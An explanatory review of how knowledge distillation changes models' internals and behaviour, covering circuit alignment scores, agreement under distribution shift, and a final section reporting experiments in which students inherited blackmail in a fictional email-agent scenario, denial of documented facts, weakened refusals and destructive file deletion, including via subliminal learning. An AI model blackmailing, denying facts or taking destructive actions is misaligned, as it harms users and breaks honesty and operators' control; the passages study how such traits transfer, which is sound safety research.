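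The pattern was less clear when Haskins and Adams compared BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, with its student DistilBERT. The matching heads were not in the positions expected from copying, although the teacher's repeated-item head was again in layer 1 and missing from the student.

A suitable control would start from the same layers but train without the teacher's probabilities. Li and colleagues built several such models, including one that started from layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 of GPT-2 and trained on half of the available data. It reached a perplexity of 46.9 on Wikipedia text, compared with 45.3 for DistilGPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If the same three heads appeared in that model, copied weights would be enough to explain them.

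### Scoring internal alignment

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams propose an automatic score. The first step is to measure each component's influence. Let $\Delta$ be a model's average logit difference and $\Delta_{-c}$ the same average with component $c$ ablated. The influence of $c$ is its effect as a fraction of the largest effect in that model:

$$I(c) = \frac{\max(0,\;\Delta-\Delta_{-c})}{\max_{c'}\,\max(0,\;\Delta-\Delta_{-c'})}$$

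The second step matches each teacher component to the most similar student component of the same type. For heads, similarity $S$ is the cosine similarity of their average activations. For MLPs, $S$ compares the three main directions in which their activations vary. Several teacher components can match the same student component.

Finally, the score averages over all the matched pairs:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i\,\bigl(1-|I_i-I'_i|\bigr)$$

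Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $S_i$ is the similarity of pair $i$, and $I_i$ and $I'_i$ are the influences of its teacher and student components. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 1.0 and 0.6 contributes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A pair with a similarity of 0.95 and influences of 0.02 and 0.01 contributes 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94, although neither component has much effect on the task.

Haskins and Adams tested four pairs of models, including Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-billion-parameter student, Minitron. Their other tasks were sequences of number words, factual questions, and indirect object identification. In the last of these, a sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off just as John gives something to the other person. The model has to supply the name "Mary". The samples were mostly larger than in the circuit analysis, so the logit differences are slightly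 different:

| Models | Task | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Minitron | Factual questions | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| Llama and Minitron | Numerals | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Numerals | 6.1 | 3.9 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Number words | 3.9 | −1.7 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Indirect object | 3.2 | −0.5 | 0.92 |
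| BERT and DistilBERT | Numerals | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.89 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Indirect object | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.88 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Number words | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 and DistilBERT (unrelated) | Numerals | 6.1 | −0.2 | 0.77 |

On all three tasks that both pairs attempted, the BERT models were closer to each other in performance than the GPT-2 models were, but had lower alignment. Haskins and Adams take this as evidence that models can produce similar outputs through different computations. The evidence is weak for the number words, where the BERT models perform similarly partly because neither can do the task. The comparison also uses average logit differences rather than agreement on individual questions.

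### Testing the alignment score

DistilGPT-2 prefers the wrong answer on average for both number words and indirect objects, yet its alignment with GPT-2 is above 0.9 on both. The score counts all 156 of GPT-2's components equally, which helps explain the high alignment. If six essential components had no counterpart in the student and contributed zero, while the other 150 contributed 0.95 each, the score would still be 0.91.

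Average CKA has a similar weakness. Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared the same two models at corresponding depths and found an average CKA of 0.92 on short stories. But when the task was to identify an indirect object, GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. None of the student's heads copied the correct name to the end of the sentence, as the teacher's "name mover" heads do. The student did much better on a task that required a year later than the one in the prompt, with 87.3% accuracy against the teacher's 94.0%. On that task, its layer-4 head 1 closely reproduced the attention pattern of the teacher's layer-9 head 1, the same pair of heads that finds the next numeral.

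Haskins and Adams validated their score by adding random noise to the student's activations. The score fell as the noise increased and levelled off at around 0.2. This shows that the score detects damage, but noise that makes the activations less similar also makes the student less competent, so top-1 agreement would presumably have fallen too. Testing whether the score detects a different method would require a student that still does the task well but computes the answer in another way.

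The score of 0.77 for GPT-2 and DistilBERT is hard to use as a baseline. DistilBERT learned from a different teacher, but it also reads text in both directions and cannot do the numeral task, and any of these differences could have lowered the score. The controls that Mason-Williams and colleagues used for outputs would be more informative, particularly a model with the student's architecture trained independently of the teacher. Without such a model, we cannot tell how much of the 0.95 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 is due to distillation.

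The score also varies with the examples and method used to calculate it. When Haskins and Adams recalculated it on 100 numeral examples, the GPT-2 pair scored 0.865 instead of 0.945. Other reasonable ways of matching components and scaling their influence gave values from 0.81 to 0.95. The order of the three teacher–student pairs stayed the same, so the score is more useful for ranking pairs than for deciding whether one pair is closely aligned.

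A study by Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, has a better baseline, though it infers computation from outputs rather than activations. The researchers masked different combinations of words in a prompt and measured the effect on the model's score for the correct answer. For two words, such as "green" and "hand" in a prompt about the expression "green hand" (a beginner), the interaction is

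$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

where $v$ is the model's score with those words visible. A large interaction means that the words have an effect together that they don't have separately. The researchers took the strongest tenth of interactions in each model and calculated how many the student shared with its teacher. For a small GPT-2 student, the overlap was 19.8% before training and 24.8% after standard distillation, compared with 10% expected by chance. Most of the final overlap was therefore there before distillation. Ordinary training on the same task might also explain some of the increase, since the baseline in this comparison was an untuned student.

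Haskins and Adams warn that a student that relies on a few heads could fail when its inputs change. They inferred this from ablations and earlier research on distilled models, and did not measure it across a range of shifted inputs. Their closest direct evidence comes from replacing numerals with number words, which lowered GPT-2's logit difference from 6.1 to 3.9 and DistilGPT-2's from 3.9 to −1.7. The student's failure on the altered inputs was visible in its outputs, while the alignment score barely changed.

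### Training for internal similarity

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) made internal similarity to the teacher part of the student's training objective. The teacher was Llama3-8B, fine-tuned for each task, and the students had 1 or 3 billion parameters. The two tasks were tracking which object was in which box and working out what a character in a story believed, even if the belief was false.

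Earlier research had already investigated the circuits for both tasks. Wadhwa and colleagues ablated the relevant heads in each model and matched each student head to the teacher head with the most similar effect on accuracy, measuring both effects from the student's original accuracy. They then trained the student to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{\text{pairs}}\bigl(1-\mathrm{CKA}\bigr)$$

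The first term penalises departures from the teacher's answers. The second penalises differences between matched heads, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5. They updated only the student's circuit heads, which were 11–15% of all its heads. The table shows accuracy for the larger student:

| Training | Boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.78 | 0.63 |
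| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Circuit heads, plus CKA with randomly matched heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Circuit heads, plus CKA between whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Circuit heads, plus CKA with matched heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The random matches made the student worse than before training, so the benefit did not come from adding just any CKA term. The advantage over whole layers was smaller and, for this student, not statistically significant on the belief task.

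Higher accuracy doesn't show that the student adopted its teacher's method, so Wadhwa and colleagues also examined the smaller student's heads on new box problems:

| Measurement | Before training | Teacher's answers only | Answers plus matched CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between matched heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention on the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation between matched heads' effects on the answer | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

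Training on answers alone improved the student's accuracy but hardly changed its CKA with the teacher. This is direct evidence that a student can learn from a teacher's outputs without adopting much of its internal computation. The large rise in CKA in the last column is unsurprising because training rewarded it. The other two measurements are better evidence that a mechanism was transferred, since training did not target them directly.

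The method requires access to the teacher's activations, a known circuit and a student that can already do the task to some extent. Matching heads by the size of their effect is crude, because two equally important heads may compute different things. All the performance results are accuracies, so we do not know whether the closer internal match also made the student repeat more of its teacher's mistakes.

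### Whether the difference matters

A different internal computation is not a fault if only behaviour matters. People who use a model see only its outputs, and the two ways of computing an absolute value are equally good for every input. Faumi and Sumanathilaka defend circuit analysis by pointing out that measures such as perplexity would not reveal DistilGPT-2's failure on indirect objects, but a simple accuracy test on 1,000 prompts did reveal it. Circuit analysis helped explain the failure but was not needed to detect it.

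The argument for inspecting a model's internal computation is that nobody can test every input. A network that only stored the answers for whole numbers from −10 to 10 would pass any test on those numbers, but anyone who inspected it could predict that it would fail at 11. If a teacher recognises boats by their hulls and its student recognises them by the surrounding water, they may agree on every photograph of a boat on water but disagree when the boat is on a trailer.

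*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2024) offers a definition that partly reconciles these positions. It counts a student as a good stand-in for its teacher if they share mechanisms, and it identifies mechanisms by how outputs respond to changes in underlying features of the data. By this definition, an evaluator could find the difference between the two boat classifiers by changing the background, without examining activations.

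Internal differences matter more directly to someone who plans to modify or monitor a model's components. A tool that reads GPT-2's layer-9 head 1 could perhaps be adapted to layer 4 of DistilGPT-2, but a tool that depends on the repeated-item head would not work there, because DistilGPT-2 has no counterpart to that head.

A practical reason to measure internal similarity would be that it predicts agreement on new inputs better than an ordinary output test does. Haskins and Adams recommend using their internal similarity score to choose between students with similar accuracy. However, their experiments compared different teachers and tasks rather than several equally accurate students of one teacher, so they do not show that the highest-scoring student would match its teacher best on new inputs.

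## Agreement under distribution shift and on rare inputs

An evaluator can test the warning from Haskins and Adams about changed inputs by measuring agreement on such inputs, without looking inside either model. The original test score can't replace this measurement, because top-1 agreement is an average over one set of inputs, and the models could disagree by any amount on others.

If the two boat classifiers from earlier also had to recognise cars, the teacher would still go by shape and the student by background, so the student would call anything on water a boat and anything on a road a car.

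| Photograph | Share of ordinary photographs | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 49% | boat | boat |
| Car on a road | 49% | car | car |
| Boat on a road | 1% | boat | car |
| Car on water | 1% | car | boat |

The two models agree on 98% of ordinary photographs but never on photographs of boats being towed along roads. If someone pasted each object onto one of the two backgrounds at random, the models would agree half the time.

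On the ordinary test, the models would disagree on about 20 of 1,000 photographs, all showing a boat on a road or a car on water. Anyone who looked through those 20 would probably spot the pattern, but the 98% agreement score doesn't show it.

Agreement on one set of inputs does limit agreement on another if the two sets are similar enough. If no input is more than $r$ times as common in the new set as in the old one, each disagreement counts for at most $r$ times as much in the new average, so

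$$\text{disagreement}_{\text{new}} \;\le\; r \times \text{disagreement}_{\text{old}}$$

With 2% disagreement on the old set and $r = 3$, disagreement on the new set can be at most 6%. For the towed boats, $r$ is at least 100, because boats on roads make up 1% of the old photographs and all of the new ones. The limit is then at least 200%, which allows any disagreement rate. For inputs that could never have appeared in the old set, there is no limit.

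### Changing one cue at a time

A counterfactual test changes one cue, such as the background, and leaves the rest of the input alone. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* reports experiments on artificial images whose cues could be changed separately. Each image joined a CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of an item of clothing, and the researchers could also scramble a small box of pixels within the photograph. The photograph, the clothing and the position of the box could each indicate the correct answer.

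There are seven ways to include at least one of these three cues. The researchers tried every combination of these seven options for training the teacher, distilling the student and testing the student, 343 in all. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and the student learned only from the teacher's probabilities.

When the box appeared in both the teacher's training images and the distillation images, the student learned to use it almost perfectly and ignored the photograph and the clothing. The teacher also relied mainly on the box, so the student was faithful in this respect, even though ignoring the box might have made it a better classifier.

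Students could also learn cues that their teacher had never seen. Suppose the teacher relies on the box, and the distillation images contain both the box and the clothing. The teacher labels these images correctly, and the student can learn from those labels to recognise the clothing. On images that contain only the clothing, the student may then be right while the teacher can only guess.

Another experiment tested how many exceptions a student needs to avoid relying on a shortcut. The inputs were strings of bits, and the correct answer was the parity of certain bits, meaning whether they contained an odd or even number of ones. The shortcut was the parity of a smaller group of bits, which matched the correct answer in a chosen share of the distillation examples. The teacher had learned only the harder rule. The student also learned it whenever some examples broke the shortcut, but took longer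 when those examples were rarer. When the shortcut worked in every example, the student never learned the harder rule, because nothing in the data distinguished the two.

The researchers also tried Jacobian matching, which penalises the student if small changes to an input affect its output differently from the teacher's. With it, the student learned the harder rule faster, but the effects in the image experiments were subtle.

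With real data, a counterfactual test requires someone to guess the relevant cue and change it without changing anything else. A boat cut out and pasted onto a road has unnatural edges, which could alter a model's answer by themselves. Pasting the same boat onto a different stretch of water would show how much the pasting itself affects the answer.

### Digits and wading birds

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, distilled three networks already trained on ImageNet into students that had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. They added a shortcut by pasting a handwritten digit into a corner of the real photographs used for distillation. Each kind of bird always had its own digit in these photographs, but the digits in the test images were random, so a student that relied only on the digit would be right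 20% of the time.

The study reports accuracy rather than agreement, so the last column of the table gives the range of agreement that the accuracies allow. The students in it learned only to match their teacher's outputs:

| Teacher and student | Images with a digit | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | None | 98.0% | 90.8% | 88.8–92.8% |
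| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | All | 97.2% | 45.6% | 42.8–48.4% |
| WideResNet101, MobileNetV4 | None | 98.4% | 90.0% | 88.4–91.6% |
| WideResNet101, MobileNetV4 | All | 98.4% | 32.0% | 30.4–33.6% |
| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormerV2 | None | 99.6% | 91.9% | 91.5–92.3% |
| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormerV2 | All | 99.6% | 24.0% | 23.6–24.4% |

The digits hardly affected the teachers, which were trained on ordinary photographs. But the digits predicted the teachers' answers on the distillation images about as well as the birds did, so a student could match its teacher on those images without learning much about birds.

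Exceptions helped less than they did with the strings of bits. When only half of the images had digits, the MobileNetV4 student was 62.7% accurate. Half of the test images also had no digit. If the student was still about 90% accurate on those, it was right on only about 35% of the test images with a digit.

Chormai and colleagues also tested four methods that match the teacher's activations as well as its outputs. With digits on every image, three of them helped somewhat in the ResNet18 pair and very little in the others. The fourth, SubDistill, first identifies the parts of the teacher's activations that matter most for the chosen classes. Its students reached 86.4%, 66.9% and 58.3%. Matching activations can therefore help a student learn the teacher's cue, depending on the method. All the methods had an advantage, however, because the researchers chose training settings using images with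 random digits, which someone unaware of the shortcut would not have had.

### Test sets from other sources

An evaluator who doesn't know which cue to change can test the student on data from another source. Kannangara and Dutta (2026) did this with small distilled language models in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A distilled DeBERTa model was 82.0% accurate on data from the same source as its training set, 78.3% on sentences from image captions, and 52.3% on HANS. HANS tests whether a model relies on shortcuts such as shared words, and random guessing would score 50%.

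Kannangara and Dutta say the gap between teachers and students is substantially larger on unfamiliar data. Their main results don't show how large the gap is because they list only the students' scores.

Their results for answering questions about a passage show how a familiar test can favour the wrong student. Two DeBERTa students learned from the same teacher, but one also trained on reworded versions of the examples. The scores measure how closely each student's answers overlap with the reference answers:

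| Distillation data | SQuAD 2.0 (familiar) | NewsQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 70.6 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Original and reworded examples | 51.5 | 54.4 | 51.9 |

An engineer who looked only at SQuAD would choose the first student, which does much worse on both new datasets. Kannangara and Dutta also propose giving more weight to examples on which the teacher's answer stays the same after rewording. This weighting added less than one point on either new dataset, so nearly all of the improvement came from the rewording itself. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that a retained score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation.

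*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) describes two ways a shift can raise disagreement between models that score each step of a chain of reasoning and flag errors using a threshold. The student's scores can move further from the teacher's, or the teacher's scores can move closer to the threshold, where a small difference can change the result. The same applies to classifiers, with the teacher's margin in place of the distance from the threshold. An evaluator can check for shrinking margins by running the teacher alone on the new inputs. This check would not detect a student that reads digits, because its teacher may remain confident about the bird.

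### Inputs drawn at random from everything possible

The model-extraction experiments by Tramèr and colleagues show how agreement on uniformly drawn inputs compares with agreement on test data. One of their teachers was a small network with 2,225 parameters that sorted census records into five classes:

| Queries to the teacher | Agreement on test data | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
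| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

With the fewest queries, the student disagreed with its teacher about three times as often on uniform inputs as on test data, but with the most queries it matched the teacher almost perfectly on both.

High agreement on uniform inputs does not guarantee high agreement on real ones. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, tried another of Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on a digit-recognition network with 486,011 parameters. The attack used only artificial images. After 102,400 queries, it had produced higher uniform agreement than the other attacks in the comparison, but its agreement on real digits was only 6.3%, which is no better than guessing. A student that started from 100 real digits and altered versions of them reached 95.1%. (These two scores give every class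 equal weight, so they differ slightly from the plain share of matching answers.)

The larger network was harder to copy, partly because the attack made only about one query for every five parameters, compared with up to five queries per parameter in the census experiment. In any case, uniform inputs are a poor test for images because nearly all of them are noise. They are more reasonable when any combination of features could plausibly occur.

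### When agreement changes predictably

These failures might suggest that agreement on familiar inputs is no guide to agreement on new ones. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a strikingly regular relationship across hundreds of independently trained networks. They measured how often pairs of networks agreed on familiar data and on shifted data. For many shifts, the results lay close to the line

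$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}}) \;=\; a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, $a$ was 0.870 and $b$ was −0.239. A pair that agrees on 90% of clear photographs would have a value of 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 ≈ 0.88 on foggy ones, which converts back to 81% agreement.

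The table shows how closely the pairs followed a line for each shift. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line explains. The last column applies each line to a pair with 90% agreement on familiar data:

| Shift | $R^2$ | Expected agreement after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 test set (10.1) | 0.997 | 81% |
| New ImageNet test set | 0.993 | 83% |
| Artificial fog | 0.996 | 81% |
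| Artificial snow | 0.974 | 76% |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 86% |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | No reliable estimate |
| Cancer tissue | 0.226 | No reliable estimate |

Accuracy usually followed almost the same line as agreement. Baek and colleagues could therefore fit the line to agreement scores on unlabelled data and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on that data. Their average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points for shifts where the line fitted well, and about 5 points for the wildlife and tissue images. On the tissue images, networks that were equally accurate on familiar data differed widely in accuracy on new data. An evaluator can detect this kind of failure without labels, because the agreement scores will not lie on a line either.

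For distillation, the line is of limited use as a forecast, because fitting it requires inputs from the new setting, and anyone who has those can measure the student's agreement with its teacher directly. The line could still show how much agreement an ordinary pair of networks loses in that setting. On the fog line, a pair that started at 98% would fall to about 94%. A student that fell from 98% to 50% would probably be relying on different cues than its teacher.

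The study did not compare any teacher with its own student. The relationship also held between stages of a single training run, so it does not require independently trained networks. But the networks in each comparison had generally learned from the same kind of data, which probably led them to rely on similar cues. The wading-bird students, by contrast, learned from images with digits that their teachers had never seen. The line is therefore more likely to apply when a student learns from its teacher's own training data than when the distillation data contain a new shortcut.

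### Disagreements too rare to appear

A test can also use the right kind of data and still miss a rare input. Suppose that a teacher and student agree on all $n$ inputs in a random sample. If their true disagreement rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence limit:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.03%, or one disagreement in every 3,300 inputs. Now suppose that a certain phrase changes the student's answer but not the teacher's, and that it occurs in one input in 100,000:

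| Random test inputs | Upper limit if all agree | Chance that the phrase appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 95% |

A test with 10,000 inputs would miss the phrase about nine times out of ten, but a service that handled 10 million requests a day would receive it about 100 times a day. If the phrase did appear once in the test, agreement would still be 99.99%, and the evaluator could easily dismiss the one mismatch as a tie between two tokens.

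The calculation assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the student will receive. If the phrase occurs only in customers' emails and the test consists of exam questions, adding more exam questions will never reveal it.

### Looking for disagreements on purpose

If the evaluator suspects that a particular phrase causes disagreement, writing prompts that contain it is far more efficient than waiting for it to turn up. Tests for specific traits use the same approach. However, the overall score then no longer estimates agreement in ordinary use. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts with the phrase and 9,000 ordinary ones, and the student disagrees with its teacher on all of the prompts with the phrase and 1% of the ordinary ones. The overall disagreement rate is 1,090 out of 10,000, or 10.9%, which depends on how many prompts of each kind the evaluator chose to write.

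If the evaluator knows how common each kind of input is, weighting can recover the average:

$$0.00001 \times 100\% \;+\; 0.99999 \times 1\% \;=\; 1.001\%$$

But this average conceals the phrase just as well as a random test would. It is more informative to report the two rates separately.

An evaluator who doesn't suspect any particular kind of input can search for inputs on which the student and teacher differ. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a search for rewritten texts that keep their meaning but change a model's prediction. One kind of rewriting removes or weakens the word that most influenced the prediction. Another inserts misleading words taken from examples that the model got wrong. To adapt this to distillation, an evaluator could run both models on every rewritten text and keep those on which their answers differ. The texts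 would not have to keep their original meaning, because the teacher's answer serves as the reference.

Such a search will easily find inputs on which the teacher is almost undecided. These can be useful for training. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports that examples close to the teacher's decision boundary, where its answer changes, bring the student's boundary closer to the teacher's. But a disagreement where the teacher is split 51% to 49% is weak evidence of a serious difference. Sorting the disagreements by the teacher's margin, largest first, puts the more important ones at the top.

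Students can rank differently on searched inputs and ordinary ones. Juuti and colleagues compared two students of a traffic-sign classifier, which had trained on differently altered images. The researchers then changed further images to push each student towards a chosen wrong answer, and counted how often the teacher gave that wrong answer too:

| Student's artificial training images | Agreement on ordinary signs | Teacher gives the chosen wrong answer |
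|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Changes aimed at other classes | 47.6% | 84.8% |

The student with colour changes was the better copy on ordinary signs, but the other student shared far more of its teacher's weaknesses.

Disagreements found by a search cannot be reweighted to estimate average agreement, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find each input. The number of disagreements also depends on how long the search ran. A single confirmed disagreement proves that the models differ, but how much reassurance an unsuccessful search provides depends on how thorough it was. To compare two students fairly, an evaluator should search against each one separately, using the same method and number of attempts. Reusing the inputs on which the first student disagreed with the teacher would make the second look better than it is.

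## Measuring whether a specific trait was passed on

An evaluator who is worried about one particular behaviour can test for it directly instead of looking for disagreements in general. The test covers three models: the teacher, the student after distillation, and the same student before it. Each model gets a score $s$, such as the share of scenarios in which it resorts to blackmail. The transfer ratio expresses the student's change as a fraction of the distance between the untrained student and the teacher:

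$$R = \frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{untrained}}}{s_{\text{teacher}} - s_{\text{untrained}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means distillation did not change the student's score, and a ratio of 1 means the student scores the same as its teacher. The ratio is above 1 if the student overshoots the teacher's score and negative if the student's score moves away from it.

### Blackmail and false denials

In 2026, researchers tested Google's Gemma 4 31B in a fictional scenario where the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that an executive is having an affair. Gemma resorted to blackmail nearly every time. The researchers then collected Gemma's responses to 20,000 ordinary training prompts and fine-tuned Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on them. Nemotron had blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs before this training (4.7%) and did so in 116 of 450 runs afterwards (25.8%), so

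$$R = \frac{25.8-4.7}{100-4.7} \approx 0.22$$

The three training runs gave ratios between about 0.17 and 0.28.

In a second experiment, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model. It denied about 44% of the documented facts when asked about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. Llama 3.2 3B denied about 1% of them before training on Qwen's responses and about 35% afterwards, a ratio of 0.79. The researchers had removed every training response that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China, but this was only 4 of 20,000. The student evidently learned to deny the facts from responses about other subjects, possibly including politics in general.

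A ratio measured on one pair of models may not apply to another. When the researchers trained the base model of Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma's responses, the trained model blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. It could follow the scenario, and in one run it set the emails about the affair aside as a personal matter.

Llama 3.2 3B also scored close to zero after training on Gemma's responses, but this result is much less informative. A model that cannot carry out the task will rarely blackmail anyone, whatever it learned from its teacher. In the first version of the test, Llama wrote up to 80 emails impersonating everyone in the scenario, and in a simplified version, almost half of its outputs broke down into gibberish.

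### Choosing the baseline

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, define the ratio with different baselines:

$$\tau = \frac{s_{\text{student of altered teacher}} - s_{\text{student of normal teacher}}}{s_{\text{altered teacher}} - s_{\text{normal teacher}}}$$

They altered each teacher by shifting its activations in a direction that made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. They then trained copies of the original model on each teacher's responses to harmless prompts. With the strongest alteration, a Qwen2.5-7B teacher complied with 92 of 100 harmful requests and its student with 60. The normal teacher complied with 4 and its student with 6, so $\tau$ is 54/88, or 0.61. Before training, the student is identical to the normal teacher and also complies with 4, so $R$ is 56/88, or 0.64. For Llama-2-7B,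 $\tau$ was 0.32.

The two definitions give similar results in this experiment because ordinary distillation barely changed the score, but this is not always the case. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to delete files and accounts. They had it write plans for safe tasks, discarded every plan that mentioned anything destructive, and trained a student from the same base model on the rest. They also trained two control students, one from a teacher trained on unrelated harmless tasks and the other from a teacher trained on the deletion tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

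The table shows how often each model's first real action was destructive when a milder one was available:

| Model | Single decision | Several turns, with a chance to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Control, harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% |

In the single-decision test, the rise attributed to the teacher's trait would be 34.3 percentage points if measured from the untrained model, but 28.6 if measured from the reversible-action control. Dang and colleagues attribute the controls' rise to the training format, which taught students to commit to an action immediately. When agents could investigate first, the controls stayed close to the untrained model but the deleting teacher's student did not. The student's average of 35.5% also comes from three training runs that varied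 widely, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

Both ratios become meaningless when the teacher's score is close to the baseline. With the weakest alteration in the refusal experiment, the Qwen teacher complied with 5 requests instead of 4, and its student with 7 instead of 6. One extra compliant response from each model therefore gives a $\tau$ of 1, which would suggest complete transfer. Reporting the raw scores next to the ratio makes such cases easy to spot.

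### Subliminal learning

A trait can pass to a student through text unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model in its system prompt (its standing instructions) that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that did not match a strict number format and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the rest. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. As a baseline, they trained a control student on numbers the model generated without the owl prompt.

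The effect also occurred with other animals, trees, and harmful tendencies, and when the training text was code or mathematical reasoning. Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait by reading the data, and language models asked to classify the data did not reliably detect it either.

A trait was generally passed on only when teacher and student shared a base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because both came from the same earlier checkpoint. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that Qwen students of OLMo teachers that favoured cats, dogs or tigers named those animals no more often than before.

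Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this condition. If student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. They also trained a digit classifier in this way, and it learned to recognise handwritten digits without seeing any of them or any of the teacher's scores for digit classes. The student that recognised 3s without having seen any had been trained on the other nine digits.

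Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, describe how the signal could build up. For each response $r$ from the prompted teacher, they calculate a preference gap:

$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{owl prompt}) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

If the neutral term is an average over several neutral prompts, the mean of $G$ over the teacher's responses equals the average KL divergence between the teacher's outputs with the owl prompt and with each neutral one, so this mean is positive whenever the owl prompt changes the outputs at all. A single response has little effect, and its gap had a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.27 with how far one training step moved the student towards the trait. When Liu and colleagues sorted responses into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Part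 of that rise comes from comparing group averages, but the result is consistent with the idea that many small effects in the same direction add up.

The effect is also fragile. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student of a wolf-loving teacher was trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, but with Qwen's default prompt it did so in only 0.9%. An evaluator who used only the default prompt would conclude that the student had not inherited the trait.

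### Why filtering often fails

The blackmail and false-denial experiments used teachers and students from different families, so subliminal learning in its usual form is unlikely to explain their results. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team studied a similar problem in Gemini, where removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from the training data often failed to remove the behaviour. They trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of the open model Olmo 3. When the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student resorted to blackmail and often doubted that the year was really 2026. It did both less when trained on Olmo's original responses, which other models had written.

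The team then looked for the prompts responsible. Replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's on the 734 prompts where either response mentioned a date removed most of the date confusion. Doing the same on 540 role-play prompts removed most of the blackmail. Deleting the prompts instead had almost no effect in either case.

The Nemotron experiment showed the same pattern. Deleting 844 role-play prompts left the blackmail rate at 26.2%, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with another model's cut it to 8.7%. In the false-denial experiment, adding 660 questions about China with honest answers reduced the student's denial rate from over 30% to about 5%.

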